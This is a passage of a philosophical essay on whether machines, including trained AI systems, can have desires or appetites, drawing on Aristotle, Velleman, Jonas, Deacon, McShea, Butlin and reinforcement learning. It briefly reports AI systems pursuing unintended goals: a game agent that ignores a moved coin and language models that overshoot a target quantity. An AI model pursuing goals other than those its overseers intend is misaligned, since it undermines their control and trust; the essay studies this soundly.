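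Velleman argues that desire does not aim at the good in this way. A person cannot desire something that seems impossible or that seems to have happened already, which suggests that desire tracks what is attainable. He finds no comparable sign that it tracks what is good. Aristotle held that only a good achievable by action can move anyone, and Velleman in effect keeps the requirement that the object be achievable but drops the requirement that it be good.

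Velleman also points out that small children want things long before they have a concept of what is worth wanting. He asks how anyone could teach a child that concept except by disciplining desires the child already has.

Velleman's most vivid examples are of people who want what is bad because it is bad. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, the defeated Satan says, "Evil be thou my Good." Anscombe suggested that Satan might despise goodness as slavish and value the freedom of not submitting. Velleman objects that this turns him into "a rather sappy Satan" who loves liberty and glory, which are good things. On Velleman's reading, Satan wants evil while knowing that it is evil. Velleman then imagines himself in despair after a profound disappointment, smashing crockery because it is a worthless thing to do. If smashing it began to seem good, even as a way of feeling better, he would stop.

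Kieran Setiya objects, according to Boyle and Lavin, that a person who acts on a reason takes it as his own reason but need not think it a good one. A man who slams a door because his wife has criticized his driving knows why he is slamming it, but he may also think that her remark is no reason at all to slam doors. If Setiya is right, the argument that Dua-Ansah sets out fails at the step from understanding why one acts to having reasons that justify the action. Dua-Ansah rejects a later step, arguing that people can have reasons that justify what they do and still see nothing good in it.

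### How defenders reply

Boyle and Lavin have a good answer to the objection about children. A child can believe that the cat is outside without having the concept of truth. We still say that the child takes it to be true, because truth is the standard for beliefs. In the same way, goodness could be the standard for a person's reasons to act, even if the person has never thought about goodness. Their reply is about beings who can reflect on their reasons. For a baby or a dog, Aristotle's view that pleasure is how the good appears answers the same objection.

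Boyle and Lavin also reply to examples of spite, such as a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racket. The player sees nothing good in a broken nose, but he may want to get even, which is a crude form of justice and so a kind of good. This reply is fairly convincing for many cases of revenge but less so here, since the opponent has only played better.

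Boyle and Lavin argue, against Setiya, that a person who acts for a reason is not just observing a fact about himself. A remark about a man's driving becomes his reason for slamming the door only because he accepts it as one. He therefore needs a ground for accepting it, and they think this must be something that seems to count in favor of slamming the door, such as that it would show how hurt he is. They connect such grounds with the general aims of the kind of creature he is, though they admit that parts of this argument are not decisive. Setiya could reply that angry people often accept a reason without any ground for doing so.

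The despair case is the hardest to answer. A defender could follow Tenenbaum and say that smashing the plates looks good in some way to Velleman's character, although he judges it worthless. But the character would stop if it looked good to him. Velleman himself writes that smashing things can "make sense" in light of despair, so a defender could count making sense as a form of good. But the thesis becomes less informative as the word "good" covers more. Fremstedal (2023) rightly remarks that even if evil of this sort is possible in principle, there need not be any actual cases, but this does not help those who think the thesis is a necessary truth about desire.

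Oderberg (2015), in *All for the Good*, expects trading counterexamples to end in stalemate, so he starts from a definition. He defines the good as the fulfillment of appetite, and appetite as any tendency that belongs to a thing's nature. Growth and health are then good for a plant, pleasure and freedom from pain are also good for an animal, and knowledge and friendship are good for a person as well. The guise of the good follows almost automatically from this definition, but Oderberg concedes that it is a lot to accept. The definition also concerns what is really good for a thing more than what appears good to it, and it is unclear which natural human tendency the squash player would fulfill with his racket.

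### If the thesis is false

The guise of the good provides a simple argument against machine desire. Whatever has a desire sees something as good, nothing seems good to a machine, and so machines have no desires. If Velleman is right that a being can desire something without seeing any good in it, this argument fails.

How much this supports the case for machine desire depends on which part of Velleman's argument one accepts. The perverse desires of Satan and the man in despair are exceptions, since many other things have seemed good to both of them. The man was disappointed because he had wanted something he thought worth having. Boyle and Lavin argue similarly that we can't say what perverse desires are perverse cases of without mentioning the capacity to see things as good. So these examples are compatible with the weaker claim that only a being to which things can appear good has desires.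 That claim still excludes the thermostat, because nothing has ever seemed good to it and it has no ordinary desires to which a perverse one could be an exception.

Velleman's positive account threatens the argument more. If desiring something is treating it as "to be brought about", and only while it seems attainable, then a chess program comes close to desiring. It selects positions to bring about, and it considers only those it can reach by legal moves. One could still object that the program has no mind and so cannot treat anything as "to be brought about". But this is a different argument, and one would have to defend it without appealing to the good.

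Even then, the program would have no appetite in Aristotle's sense unless it felt pleasure or pain. Someone who accepts Velleman's account could therefore consistently hold that machines have desires but no appetites.

### If "appears good" describes only a function

Defenders of machine desire could instead keep the thesis and argue that some things do seem good to a machine. They could say that an outcome appears good to a system when some state inside it ranks that outcome above others, guides its behavior accordingly, and can be wrong by some standard. On this functional reading, the position with the extra rook did appear good to the chess program. The thermostat is a borderline case, since it compares a reading with a setting but does not rank outcomes.

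A functional reading can be less generous than this. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and What it's Rational to Do*, defends a version of the guise of the good in which basic desires make us responsive to reasons for acting because that is their biological function. Hunger's function, for instance, would be to alert an animal to its reasons to eat. Extending this account to a chess program would require showing that a function given by a programmer can play the same role as one that comes from evolution. The program's scores do have the function of picking out good moves, but good moves matter to whoever is using the program.

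The generous reading also implies that a travel website can have desires, which its defenders may not want to accept. A website might rank flights, automatically book the one it labels "best", and sometimes get it wrong because an airline has changed its prices. It would then have a state that ranks outcomes, guides what it does and can be wrong, so on this reading the flight would appear good to the website. Defenders could accept this and say that such desires are very simple, or they could require that the outcome be good or bad for the system itself, a requirement that both the website and the chess program would fail.

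## Whether appetite requires a living body

The founders of cybernetics thought they could explain purpose without asking whether anything is good or bad for the system. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argued that a thing behaves purposefully when signals from a goal guide what it does, and gave the example of a torpedo that seeks its target. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it.

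Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at a system's inputs and outputs, not its inner workings. They called behavior purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed toward some final condition, such as contact between a torpedo and a ship. A clock has a purpose for its maker, but its hands are not moving toward any final position. Someone can aim a gun at a target, but can also fire it at random. The torpedo's own mechanism steers it toward its target. If it veers to the left of the ship, it uses the ship's sound to turn back to the right, and the correction shrinks as the error does. Engineers call this negative feedback. A snake may strike at a frog too quickly to correct its course, but it still needs a signal from the frog beforehand.

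Rosenblueth and colleagues used lifting a glass of water as their human example. A person who does this chooses to drink, but not which muscles to contract. In patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. They compared this to a machine that overcorrects, and suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback.

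The comparison is a good one, but it also shows that their feedback account explains how a hand reaches a glass, not why a thirsty person finds the water attractive. The patient may want the water as much as anyone does even though the feedback has gone wrong, and there is no sign that the torpedo wants the ship even if its feedback works perfectly.

### Jonas's reply

Hans Jonas made a similar complaint in "Cybernetics and Purpose", an essay from the early 1950s. Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, describes the essay's central thought experiment. If a human pilot steers a torpedo, the purpose is the pilot's. Jonas saw no reason to think that replacing the pilot with a regulator that connects the sensors to the rudder would give a purpose to the regulator or to the torpedo as a whole. In his view, the torpedo would still be an instrument of the people who launched it.

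Jonas thought that the cyberneticists had copied how animals perceive and move but had left out appetite, which he traced to the way organisms stay alive. An organism constantly replaces the matter in its body, so it does not depend on any particular matter, but it can never stop needing more. Jonas called this "needful freedom". An animal's food is usually some distance away, so the animal has to perceive it, go on wanting it and travel to it.

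We can set out his argument like this:

1. A feedback machine senses things, moves, and uses what it senses to correct its movements.
2. Sensing and moving give a thing a purpose of its own only if it has an appetite for what it is after.
3. Only a thing with needs of its own can have appetites.
4. Only a thing that must keep acting in order to go on existing has needs of its own.
5. Organisms must do this, and machines do not have to.

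It follows that feedback does not give a machine a purpose of its own.

Jonas's description of feedback machines is accurate for the torpedo. Later machines can also plan and remember, but neither ability is an appetite, so he could extend the description to cover those machines.

Whether purpose requires appetite depends partly on what "purpose" means. For Rosenblueth and colleagues, purpose required only behavior that one can interpret as directed to a goal. The torpedo's behavior meets that standard, and Jonas has not shown otherwise. But if the question is whether the torpedo moves itself as an animal does, Jonas's requirement of appetite is reasonable, for the same reason that smell alone could not explain why one dog ran to the liver and another backed away.

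The claim that appetites require needs is harder to defend. Pacific salmon swim up rivers to spawn and die soon afterward, so the desire that drives them does nothing to keep them alive. Jonas could reply that only a creature with needs could have come to have such a desire. That is probably true of salmon, because natural selection works on things that feed and reproduce. But this concerns how salmon got their desires, and leaves open whether someone could build something with a similar desire but no needs.

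Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, offer a way to widen the idea of need. They also ground goals in self-maintenance, but they include maintaining an organism's sensorimotor organization, roughly its established ways of perceiving and moving. A dog's evening walk might then matter to the dog because it keeps up one of these patterns, even though the dog would survive without it. This helps explain habits, but it helps less with the salmon, whose habits will soon end with its death.

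Jonas tied needs to continual activity because a machine exists whether it is running or switched off, whereas an organism that stops is dead. Tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss and water, are one exception, since they can dry out, shut down almost completely for years and revive when they get wet. But a dried tardigrade presumably wants nothing, and it revives only because its structure has survived. The broader point that organisms have needs of their own also seems right, since a tardigrade needs water for its own sake, while a statue "needs" repair only because somebody cares about it.

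The last premise is true of torpedoes but may not be true of every possible machine. Sachs agrees with Jonas that feedback is not enough, but argues that recent theoretical biology can explain need scientifically. On this account, living things take in energy and matter from outside, and their parts maintain one another. The heart supplies the lungs with blood, for example, and the lungs supply the heart with oxygen. An organism needs whatever keeps this process going. Jonas thought that "life can only be known by life", meaning that we recognize need in other creatures because we have felt it ourselves. If Sachs is right, need depends on how a thing is organized, and Jonas's argument gives no reason to think engineers could never organize a machine that way.

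### Deacon's mutually sustaining processes

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has tried to show how the simplest thing with an end of its own could arise from ordinary chemistry. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) distinguish two kinds of end state. An end state is "terminal" if the process reaches it without being pushed, as when sugar spreads evenly through tea. It is a "target" if reaching it takes work against what would otherwise happen, as when someone lifts a box onto a shelf. They count only processes with targets as purposive.

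Order by itself does not give a process a target. The whirlpool in a draining bath has a regular shape, but it lasts only as long as the water does, and it helps the water run out. Deacon's idea is that two processes of this self-defeating kind could keep each other from finishing. His model is an imaginary particle called an autogen, which resembles a virus but does not need a host cell. It works as follows:

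1. Two kinds of molecule, A and B, each speed up the formation of the other from raw materials nearby. Left alone, this reaction accelerates and then dies down as the raw materials run out and the molecules drift apart.
2. Molecules of another kind fit together into a closed shell, much as a crystal grows. Left alone, the shell stops growing when it has taken up most of the loose shell molecules around it.
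3. Suppose the reaction between A and B also gives off shell molecules as a by-product. Shells will then form most readily where the reaction is fastest, and they will probably enclose some of A and B.
4. The closed shell keeps A and B together and cuts them off from the raw materials, so the reaction stops before it has used everything up.
5. If something breaks the shell where there are raw materials, the reaction starts again and makes more shell molecules, and the particle closes up. If the pieces scatter, two particles may form instead of one.

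García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, argue that good and bad first arise with systems that are always at risk of falling apart and whose own activity helps preserve them. Such a system can benefit from its activity or be harmed without it, whether or not anyone is watching. A thermostat is not such a system, because its activity does nothing to preserve it.

The autogen is a thought experiment, although Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe it in enough detail for chemists to test. Even if chemists made one, it would fall well short of having appetite, because a closed autogen does nothing and a broken one repairs itself without perceiving anything. In Aristotle's terms, it would be closer to a plant than to an animal. Deacon's model may explain how something can be good for a thing, a condition the chess program did not meet, but not how anything could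 appear good to that thing.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas's account allows for a machine with ends of its own. They say that a great many physical processes could have the required organization, in which parts make and repair one another, so the parts would not have to be biological. Torpedoes and chess programs lack this organization. A machine that had it would still need something more before it could want anything.

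### Desires built from simpler desires

*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, tries to fill part of this gap. "Homuncular" theories explain a mind by simpler parts that are themselves a little like minds. Late in life, Dennett suggested that a genuine mind needs parts with simpler forms of caring and agency. The talk develops this into the claim that complex desires must consist of simpler ones, down to processes like Deacon's, whose components care about nothing.

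One argument that appetite requires a living body compares a corporation with a volunteer club. A corporation that replaces an employee goes on pursuing profit as before, but a club's goals change when it gains or loses members, because they come from what the members want. If three birdwatchers join a hiking club, for instance, the walks may become slower and start earlier. According to the argument, a genuine mind's desires depend on its parts as the club's goals depend on its members.

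The other argument is that such desires are harder to satisfy by deception. Someone could satisfy a corporation's desire for profit, in a sense, by changing numbers in a spreadsheet. Fooling the hiking club would require fooling the birdwatchers about the birds and everyone else about whatever they came for. The talk uses this to explain why people doubt that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, cares about winning. Its model of the game is complex, but its goal is as simple as a thermostat's. The talk suggests that the same may be true of language models.

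Neither argument is decisive. A dog replaces much of the lining of its gut every few days and still wants the same food, so in this respect its cells are more like employees than club members. A defender could answer that the new cells want the same things as the old ones, but that reply requires evidence that a gut cell wants anything. The comparison with a club is persuasive because the club's members are people, who already have desires.

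Animals are also easier to fool than the argument suggests. In the 1950s, experimenters found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a weak current into certain parts of their own brains, and some neglected food to do it. One electrode was enough, however many parts of the rat were involved in caring. This may suggest that a creature can have strong desires and still be easy to fool, so a machine that is easily fooled about its goal might have desires too.

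The talk concludes that minds may require the kind of caring found in living systems. It defines that caring by how a system's parts work, so a non-biological machine could in principle have it and want things. An ordinary computer would not qualify, even running a more capable program, because its transistors have nothing at stake.

### McShea's containing fields

The biologist Daniel McShea starts from behavior, as the cyberneticists did, but explains it by how things are arranged in space. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, take two signs of goal-directedness from earlier philosophers. Unlike a thrown ball, a goal-directed thing returns to its course after a disturbance and can reach its goal from many starting points.

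McShea explains a goal-directed thing as a small thing inside a large field that directs it. The sound spreading from a ship, for example, surrounds a torpedo and so can correct its course wherever it strays. A dung beetle uses light from the sky to roll its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky. The beetles could no longer find their way from the pile, although their legs and brains were working normally.

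McShea then applies this arrangement to the brain, proposing that a want is a large pattern of activity, probably neural, that surrounds the smaller mechanisms for thinking and moving. For example, a man walks to the post office to mail a letter. A neighbor stops him and a dog chases him off the sidewalk, but he still wants to mail the letter, and that want brings him back to his route. The want changes slowly, even as the thoughts and movements within it vary from moment to moment.

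Like Aristotle, McShea thinks that reasoning alone does not move anyone to act. In *Teleology*, an introduction to his theory, he imagines a purely logical being that meets a charging bear. It correctly concludes that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but does nothing, because no conclusion about the facts includes caring about them. He had already argued in *Machine wanting* (2013) that a machine of pure logic will never want anything. But he thought that a machine arranged with the right containing field might. The field could exist only in software, although he suspected that physical containment works better and might require new hardware.

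Of the accounts here, McShea's is the most favorable to machines. It might even apply to a language-model agent searching for a cheaper supplier. The text of the agent's task is available at every step, and it brings the agent back to the search after a page fails to load or an irrelevant result leads it off course. One could call this text a virtual field. It is unclear whether the text contains the agent's reasoning in McShea's sense, since he wrote before such agents existed.

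The account's main weakness is how broadly it applies. McShea and Babcock say that a ball in a bowl "wants" to get to the bottom, using quotation marks to signal an enormous difference in complexity. Babcock and McShea credit hurricanes with some agency because the rotating storm directs the eye inside it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon disagree because a hurricane uses up the heat that drives it and does no work to save itself. They seem to be right about what matters for desire, since the storm goes where conditions take it and does not find cold water unpleasant.

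McShea's theory also does not explain what makes something a want. The two dogs stood in the same cloud of liver smell, so the outer field cannot explain why they went in opposite directions. McShea could say that their inner fields differed, but the size of an inner field does not explain why one makes liver attractive and the other repulsive. McShea and Babcock call their account of wanting speculative and acknowledge that it has no support from neuroscience yet.

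### A robot with a set point of 80

Neither Deacon nor McShea gives a formula for how much a hungry animal should value a meal. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed one in 2014, in a theory they called homeostatic reinforcement learning. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within a healthy range. In their theory, an animal's drive is the distance between its present condition and a set point, and the reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces the drive. With a single quantity, the simplest version is:

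drive = |set point − current level|

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose a robot has a set point of 80 percent for its battery. If it charges from 50 to 65, its drive falls from 30 to 15, so the reward is 15. If it charges from 75 to 90, its drive rises from 5 to 10, so the reward is −5. The robot gains 15 points of charge both times, but the charge is worth having only the first time. The rabbit that had eaten too many carrots was in a similar position.

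The robot also cannot gain total reward by letting its battery run down and then recharging. Falling from 80 to 50 gives a reward of −30, and climbing back to 80 gives +30. In general, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Keramati and Gutkin also gave less weight to later rewards, so the robot does better by getting back to 80 soon.

Their full formula can combine several needs and raise each distance to a power. If the robot's drive is the square of the distance, charging from 50 to 65 gives a reward of 900 − 225 = 675, and charging from 20 to 35 gives 3,600 − 2,025 = 1,575. The same amount of charge is now worth more to a robot with less charge, just as a sandwich is worth more to a hungrier person.

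This captures Aristotle's point that what attracts an animal depends on its condition. *The Road to Wanting*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that cells and bodies are full of processes like thermostats, and describes even a thermostat's behavior as a little like wanting, though it lacks important components.

The robot lacks a reason for the number 80. If an engineer changed it to 10, the robot would avoid its charger and earn rewards for running down, and nothing in the robot would make this a mistake. A rabbit's set points can also change, but if a disease made the rabbit stop eating at half its healthy weight, the change would be bad for the rabbit. The rabbit's set points can be wrong by the standard of its own life, whereas the standard for the robot's is what its users want from it.

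The robot also has little to lose if its battery goes flat, because someone can charge it next week and it will carry on. And the formula does not require the robot to feel anything. Keramati and Gutkin were modeling how animals learn, and their theory can be correct about animals without implying that everything that follows the formula has an appetite.

### Machines that look after themselves

Machines that recharge themselves have existed since the late 1940s, when the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots called tortoises. They explored the floor, and when their batteries ran low they headed for a lighted hutch to recharge. A robot vacuum cleaner does much the same.

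More recent systems learn to regulate themselves. In *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*, Yoshida and colleagues (2024) trained simulated creatures by rewarding them only for keeping their internal conditions near set points. They compared several ways of calculating the reward, and basing it on the fall in drive worked best. The trained creatures behaved differently depending on their internal state. This is better evidence of something like appetite than the tortoise's return to its hutch, because nobody wrote a rule for each behavior. But the creature's hunger was a number in a program, and its body would not decay if the program stopped.

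Language models do less well at this kind of task. *BioBlue* (2025) tested whether they could keep a simulated quantity near a target over many steps. They often succeeded at first, but in some tests they later ignored the target and kept increasing the quantity. The models had only a written instruction to stop at a certain point, and nothing like the rabbit's fullness.

*Robot metabolism* (2025) describes the machine that comes closest to having something like nutrition. Researchers at Columbia University built robots from bars that can lengthen, shorten and join together with magnets, and showed that such a robot can grow by taking in more bars from its surroundings. One pyramid-shaped robot added a bar, used it as a walking stick, and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. Unlike electricity from a charger, the extra bar became part of the robot's body. But the robot did not make the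 bars, and picking one up does not show that it wanted one. A machine could presumably combine such a body with a drive to find spare parts, which would satisfy much of what Jonas asked for.

### Whether appetite has to be felt

Suppose a machine replaces its worn parts and seeks new ones more urgently as the old ones fail. It would have needs and something that works like hunger. For Aristotle, it would have appetite only if the parts were pleasant to it, and people usually think of pleasure as something felt.

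Appetite and enjoyment do not always occur together. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting from liking, and some people with addictions crave a drug intensely although they no longer enjoy it much. But the craving is usually unpleasant, and the drug may still seem attractive beforehand. These cases therefore show that satisfying an appetite need not feel good, but not that a being that had never felt anything could have an appetite.

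In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a 2026 talk, the philosopher Patrick Butlin proposes what a system would need to have experiences that feel good or bad. Such an experience must pick out an action, situation or stimulus, either present or imagined, such as touching a bruise, seeing a beautiful view or meeting a rearing cobra. It must also motivate a response that amounts to an evaluation of that thing. Someone who stops touching the bruise, or learns not to touch it again, is treating the touching as bad. Butlin tentatively adds that the experience should feed into further thinking instead of causing the action directly. Finally, the experience must be conscious.

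The requirement about the response is meant to exclude mere habit. Training might make an animal turn left whenever it reaches a certain junction, but turning left is not a way of treating the junction as good or bad. An animal would treat the cobra as good by approaching it, or as bad by backing away.

A robot that heads for its dock whenever its charge drops below 60 is like the animal at the junction, at least if the low reading triggers the movement directly. A more sophisticated robot might predict what would happen if it charged to 65 or to 90, score each outcome, and use the scores to decide what to do. Its scores would pick out imagined situations and motivate the robot to pursue or avoid them, so they could meet all of Butlin's conditions except consciousness. Butlin considers AlphaGo in a similar way, since part of the program evaluates possible future positions and so affects which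 moves it makes. *Desire homuncularism* treats the same program as a clear case of not caring. Both can be right if an evaluation can have the structure of a pleasant experience without anyone enjoying it.

Butlin also replies to the claim that only living, self-maintaining systems can have such experiences. Animals find some things pleasant or unpleasant because of events outside their bodies, such as those involved in reproduction. A system that is not alive could copy the internal processes behind these experiences. Since what a being experiences depends on its internal processes, that system should have the experiences too.

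This is a good argument against the view that every pleasure must serve survival. It is weaker against Jonas, because metabolism also goes on inside an animal. If feeling depends on the chemistry of a living body, copying only the brain's signals would leave out a necessary internal process. Butlin must also assume that a nonliving system can reproduce everything inside the animal that is relevant to experience.

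### Living matter or living organization

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Hunger, for example, is the state that arises from lack of food, makes food attractive, and leads to eating. On this view, anything with a state that plays the whole role is hungry, whatever it is made of. Similarly, a heart valve doesn't have to be made of flesh, and surgeons replace failing valves with ones made of metal and plastic.

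Sachs, Deacon and McShea all explain purpose by organization, so none of them gives a reason to think that purpose requires living matter. Butlin's functional conditions don't mention living matter either. Rosenblueth and colleagues expected engineers to build robots from metal and vacuum tubes, but allowed that someone might someday build a cat from proteins.

Aristotle only partly supports functionalism. If the soul is the form of a body, it might exist in different materials, as a statue's shape can. But he also noted that a saw cannot be made of wool. Some functions need a particular kind of matter, and appetite could be one of them, since he thought that desire has a material side. A functionalist can accept the point about saws, since a saw needs a hard material and steel is not the only one. Nobody has yet identified anything that appetite needs and only living tissue can provide,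 but the question remains open.

The functionalist also has to decide how much of the organization matters. If only the part that compares, predicts and scores matters, the robot with a set point of 80 may already have a simple appetite. If the organization must include parts that wear out and rebuild one another, no present computer has it, although a machine of metal and plastic someday might. And if the role of hunger includes making food pleasant, the functionalist also has to explain pleasure in terms of organization.

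A functionalist has to decide whether Yoshida's simulated creatures could be hungry. A simulated calculator really does add, so if hunger is more like adding, a creature in a program could be hungry. But a simulated storm makes nobody wet, and if hunger is more like a storm, the creature would need a real body that could run out of food. Jonas's argument favors the storm comparison, because the creature's virtual starvation destroys nothing unless the programmers decide it should.

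## Whether systems trained by reward have desires

Most systems trained by reward learn to get more of the points their designers award, perhaps for winning a game or passing a software test. They have no set levels to maintain and no body to look after. Whether learning this way could give a system desires depends partly on what the reward does, most of which can be seen in a single step of learning.

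### What one reward does

Many of these programs keep an estimate for every action they could take in every situation. The estimate predicts how much reward will follow from that action, both at once and later. In Q-learning, a standard method, the program corrects an estimate each time it tries the action:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + discount × best next value − old estimate)

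Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner in the hall has an estimate of 2 for going through the kitchen door. It goes through, picks up a gram of crumbs on the threshold and gets a reward of 1. Its estimate for the best action now available in the kitchen is 5. The designers set the discount factor at 0.9, so that later rewards count for a little less than immediate ones, and the learning rate at 0.1, so that one lucky trip does not change the estimate too much.

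new estimate = 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 5 − 2) = 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35

The error, 3.5, is the amount by which the trip turned out better than the old estimate. The program moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the better figure. If the same thing happens on the next trip, the estimate rises to 2.665, and after many such trips it settles near 5.5.

Most of the rise comes from the reward expected in the kitchen, since the estimate would have gone up to 2.25 even with no crumbs on the threshold. Once the door has a higher value, the estimate for the action that led to it will rise too. Credit for a reward passes back in this way along the actions that led to it, as Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. A program can therefore learn to prefer an action that brings less reward immediately but leads to more later.

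The arithmetic of reward does not support treating a positive reward as a small pleasure or a negative one as a small pain. Suppose the robot gets 1 for a gram of dirt, loses 5 for a collision and gets nothing for crossing bare floor. An engineer could add 10 to the reward at every step, so that dirt earns 11, bare floor 10 and a collision 5. If the task never ends and the discount is 0.9, this adds 100 to the true value of every action, so the actions keep the same ranking. The robot will still learn to steer around chair legs, although it no longer gets negative rewards. If the numbers were pleasures and pains, the engineer would have removed the robot's pain without changing what it learns to do.

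The error is arguably a better counterpart to pleasure than the reward is, because pleasure also depends on comparison. A dog that expected steak, for example, may find a biscuit disappointing. But a computer that corrects its weather forecasts also calculates errors, and nobody supposes that it feels pleasure when it does.

### Where the desire might be

One might look for a trained system's desire in the reward signal, in the values it has learned, or in whatever it pursues after the rewards stop. People who disagree about machine desire are sometimes talking about different things on this list.

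The reward signal is the least likely candidate for desire in these systems. For Aristotle, desire causes movement, whereas a reward comes after the action and affects only the system's later behavior. The system may not even represent the reward. *Physics of RL*, an essay on how training shapes the reasoning of AI models, points out that in the extreme case a model could memorize a good action for every situation. A system might still come to want reward, as a child can come to want praise, but the reward would then be the object of its desire, not the desire itself.

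Learned values are better candidates for desires, because they exist before the action and help to explain it. The robot goes into the kitchen because its estimate for the kitchen is high, and the estimate can be wrong if someone has just mopped. But a learned value is a prediction, and the program revises it in light of evidence, much as a person revises a belief. Jebari and Lundborg thought that evidence about the world could correct beliefs but not desires. By that standard, the robot has something like a belief that the kitchen will bring reward. It acts on this estimate only because its programmers made it pick the action with the highest estimate.

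A trained system can pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. If this program desired anything, it was apparently to reach the end of the level, which nobody had meant to reward.

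A trained system may also pursue many things with no single aim behind them. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing language models in terms of cognitive patterns, which are separate computations inside a model that influence its actions. Each pattern may become active only in certain contexts. In one example, a robot grabs trash whenever its trash detector responds to something near the center of its view. Training gives some of these patterns more influence and others less. Aristotle would not object to the variety, since an animal can be thirsty and angry at once. But the trash-grabbing pattern could make the robot act without making trash attractive to it.

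Of the three candidates, the trained system's pursuits come closest to answering Aristotle's question of what moves an animal now. They are also the hardest to identify, because watching a system pursue something does not show why it does so.

### Learning to act for later reward

Butlin argues that reinforcement learning makes a system an agent, in a minimal sense, and that supervised learning does not. In supervised learning, the system is given the correct answer for each example. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned this way to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. For each picture, it assigned a probability to every category, and the training algorithm then used the correct label to adjust it so that it would do better on similar pictures.

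Butlin compares AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen's pixels, with the score as its reward. Nobody told DQN which move was correct. A move that did not change the score could still be the only way to reach a position where points were available. DQN's moves also affected its next input, whereas AlexNet's answer to one picture did not affect which picture came next. So unlike AlexNet, DQN could learn to make a move because of what the move would lead to.

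This argument revises a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that behavior is action when thought controls it and that this control has to come from learning. Suppose a bird pecks at a red pellet, likes the taste and learns to peck at red pellets in particular. Something in its visual system responds to red pellets, and learning connects it to the pecking for that reason. Dretske counted the pecking as action. Butlin objects that AlexNet would also qualify, because it develops an internal pattern for pandas, for example, and learns to output "panda" when that pattern occurs. Butlin therefore adds the condition that the learning must be sensitive to how outputs contribute to reward over a whole series of interactions.

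The extra condition excludes a program that works out which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation the program faces next. It also excludes a robot whose programmer gave it an efficient route through a maze, since the robot has learned nothing.

Butlin uses the same condition to separate a function from a goal. A heart has a function because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping blood, but the heart is not an agent and has no goal. Training can likewise give part of a network a function by preserving that part for its effects. On this account, a whole system has a goal only if it came to produce its outputs because they tend to bring more reward over time.

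Because the account depends on a system's history, a program remains an agent after its engineers stop training it, but a second program trained by supervised learning to copy its every move would not be an agent. This is awkward because companies now often train a small language model on the answers of a larger one, and the two may behave very similarly. Butlin accepts this consequence, and also holds that "swampman", an imaginary perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. For Aristotle, an active desire is a change going on in an animal, so it is hard to see why a dog that formed in the same way could not desire a sausage as soon as it smelled one.

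In 2022, Butlin did not count language models trained only to predict text as agents. Their predictions do not affect which text they see next in training, so they cannot learn to write one word for the sake of what it makes possible later. At that time, developers had only recently begun to add reinforcement learning. They now routinely train language-model agents on tasks with many steps, where opening a file or running a program changes what the model reads next. Such agents appear to meet Butlin's conditions. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further and holds that systems that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead may reasonably count as acting for reasons.

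Butlin's 2022 account draws a real distinction by requiring more of a goal than self-correcting behavior, which even a thermostat shows. Butlin does not offer it as a description of what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. The account also does not address Aristotle's requirement that the object appear good or pleasant. DQN would satisfy all of Butlin's conditions even if a high score had never seemed good or pleasant to it.

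### Desire as treating something as a reward

In the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory, to desire a thing is to treat it as a reward. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* sets out the theory and applies it to computer programs. Schroeder described three "faces" of desire. People who want something tend to act so as to get it, tend to feel pleasure when they get it, and treat it as a reward. Most philosophers have defined desire by the tendency to act or the tendency to feel pleasure, which Schroeder thought were only common effects of desire.

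A system treats something as a reward, in this sense, if representing it as having happened would produce a learning signal in that system. For example, a girl who wants a gold star takes out the classroom trash and sees a star go up beside her name. Seeing it sets off a signal in her brain that makes her more likely to help again. She wants the star, not the signal, which she may know nothing about.

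Tan argues against defining desire by action using the Weather Watchers, creatures imagined by the philosopher Galen Strawson. They cannot move, but they feel hope when the sun shines and fear when it storms. They seem to treat good weather as a reward, although they have no tendency to do anything about it. The example counts against defining desire by action, but it doesn't support defining it by a learning signal, since we credit the creatures with desires because of their hope and fear.

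Tan argues against defining desire by pleasure, citing a 1991 experiment on hospitalized people with heroin addiction. They pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a small dose of morphine, but would not do so for salt water, even though they reported no pleasure from the morphine and rated it as worthless. Tan concludes that they treated the dose as a reward without enjoying it. But the drug may have seemed attractive beforehand, as with other cravings, and that is enough to make it an apparent good in Aristotle's sense.

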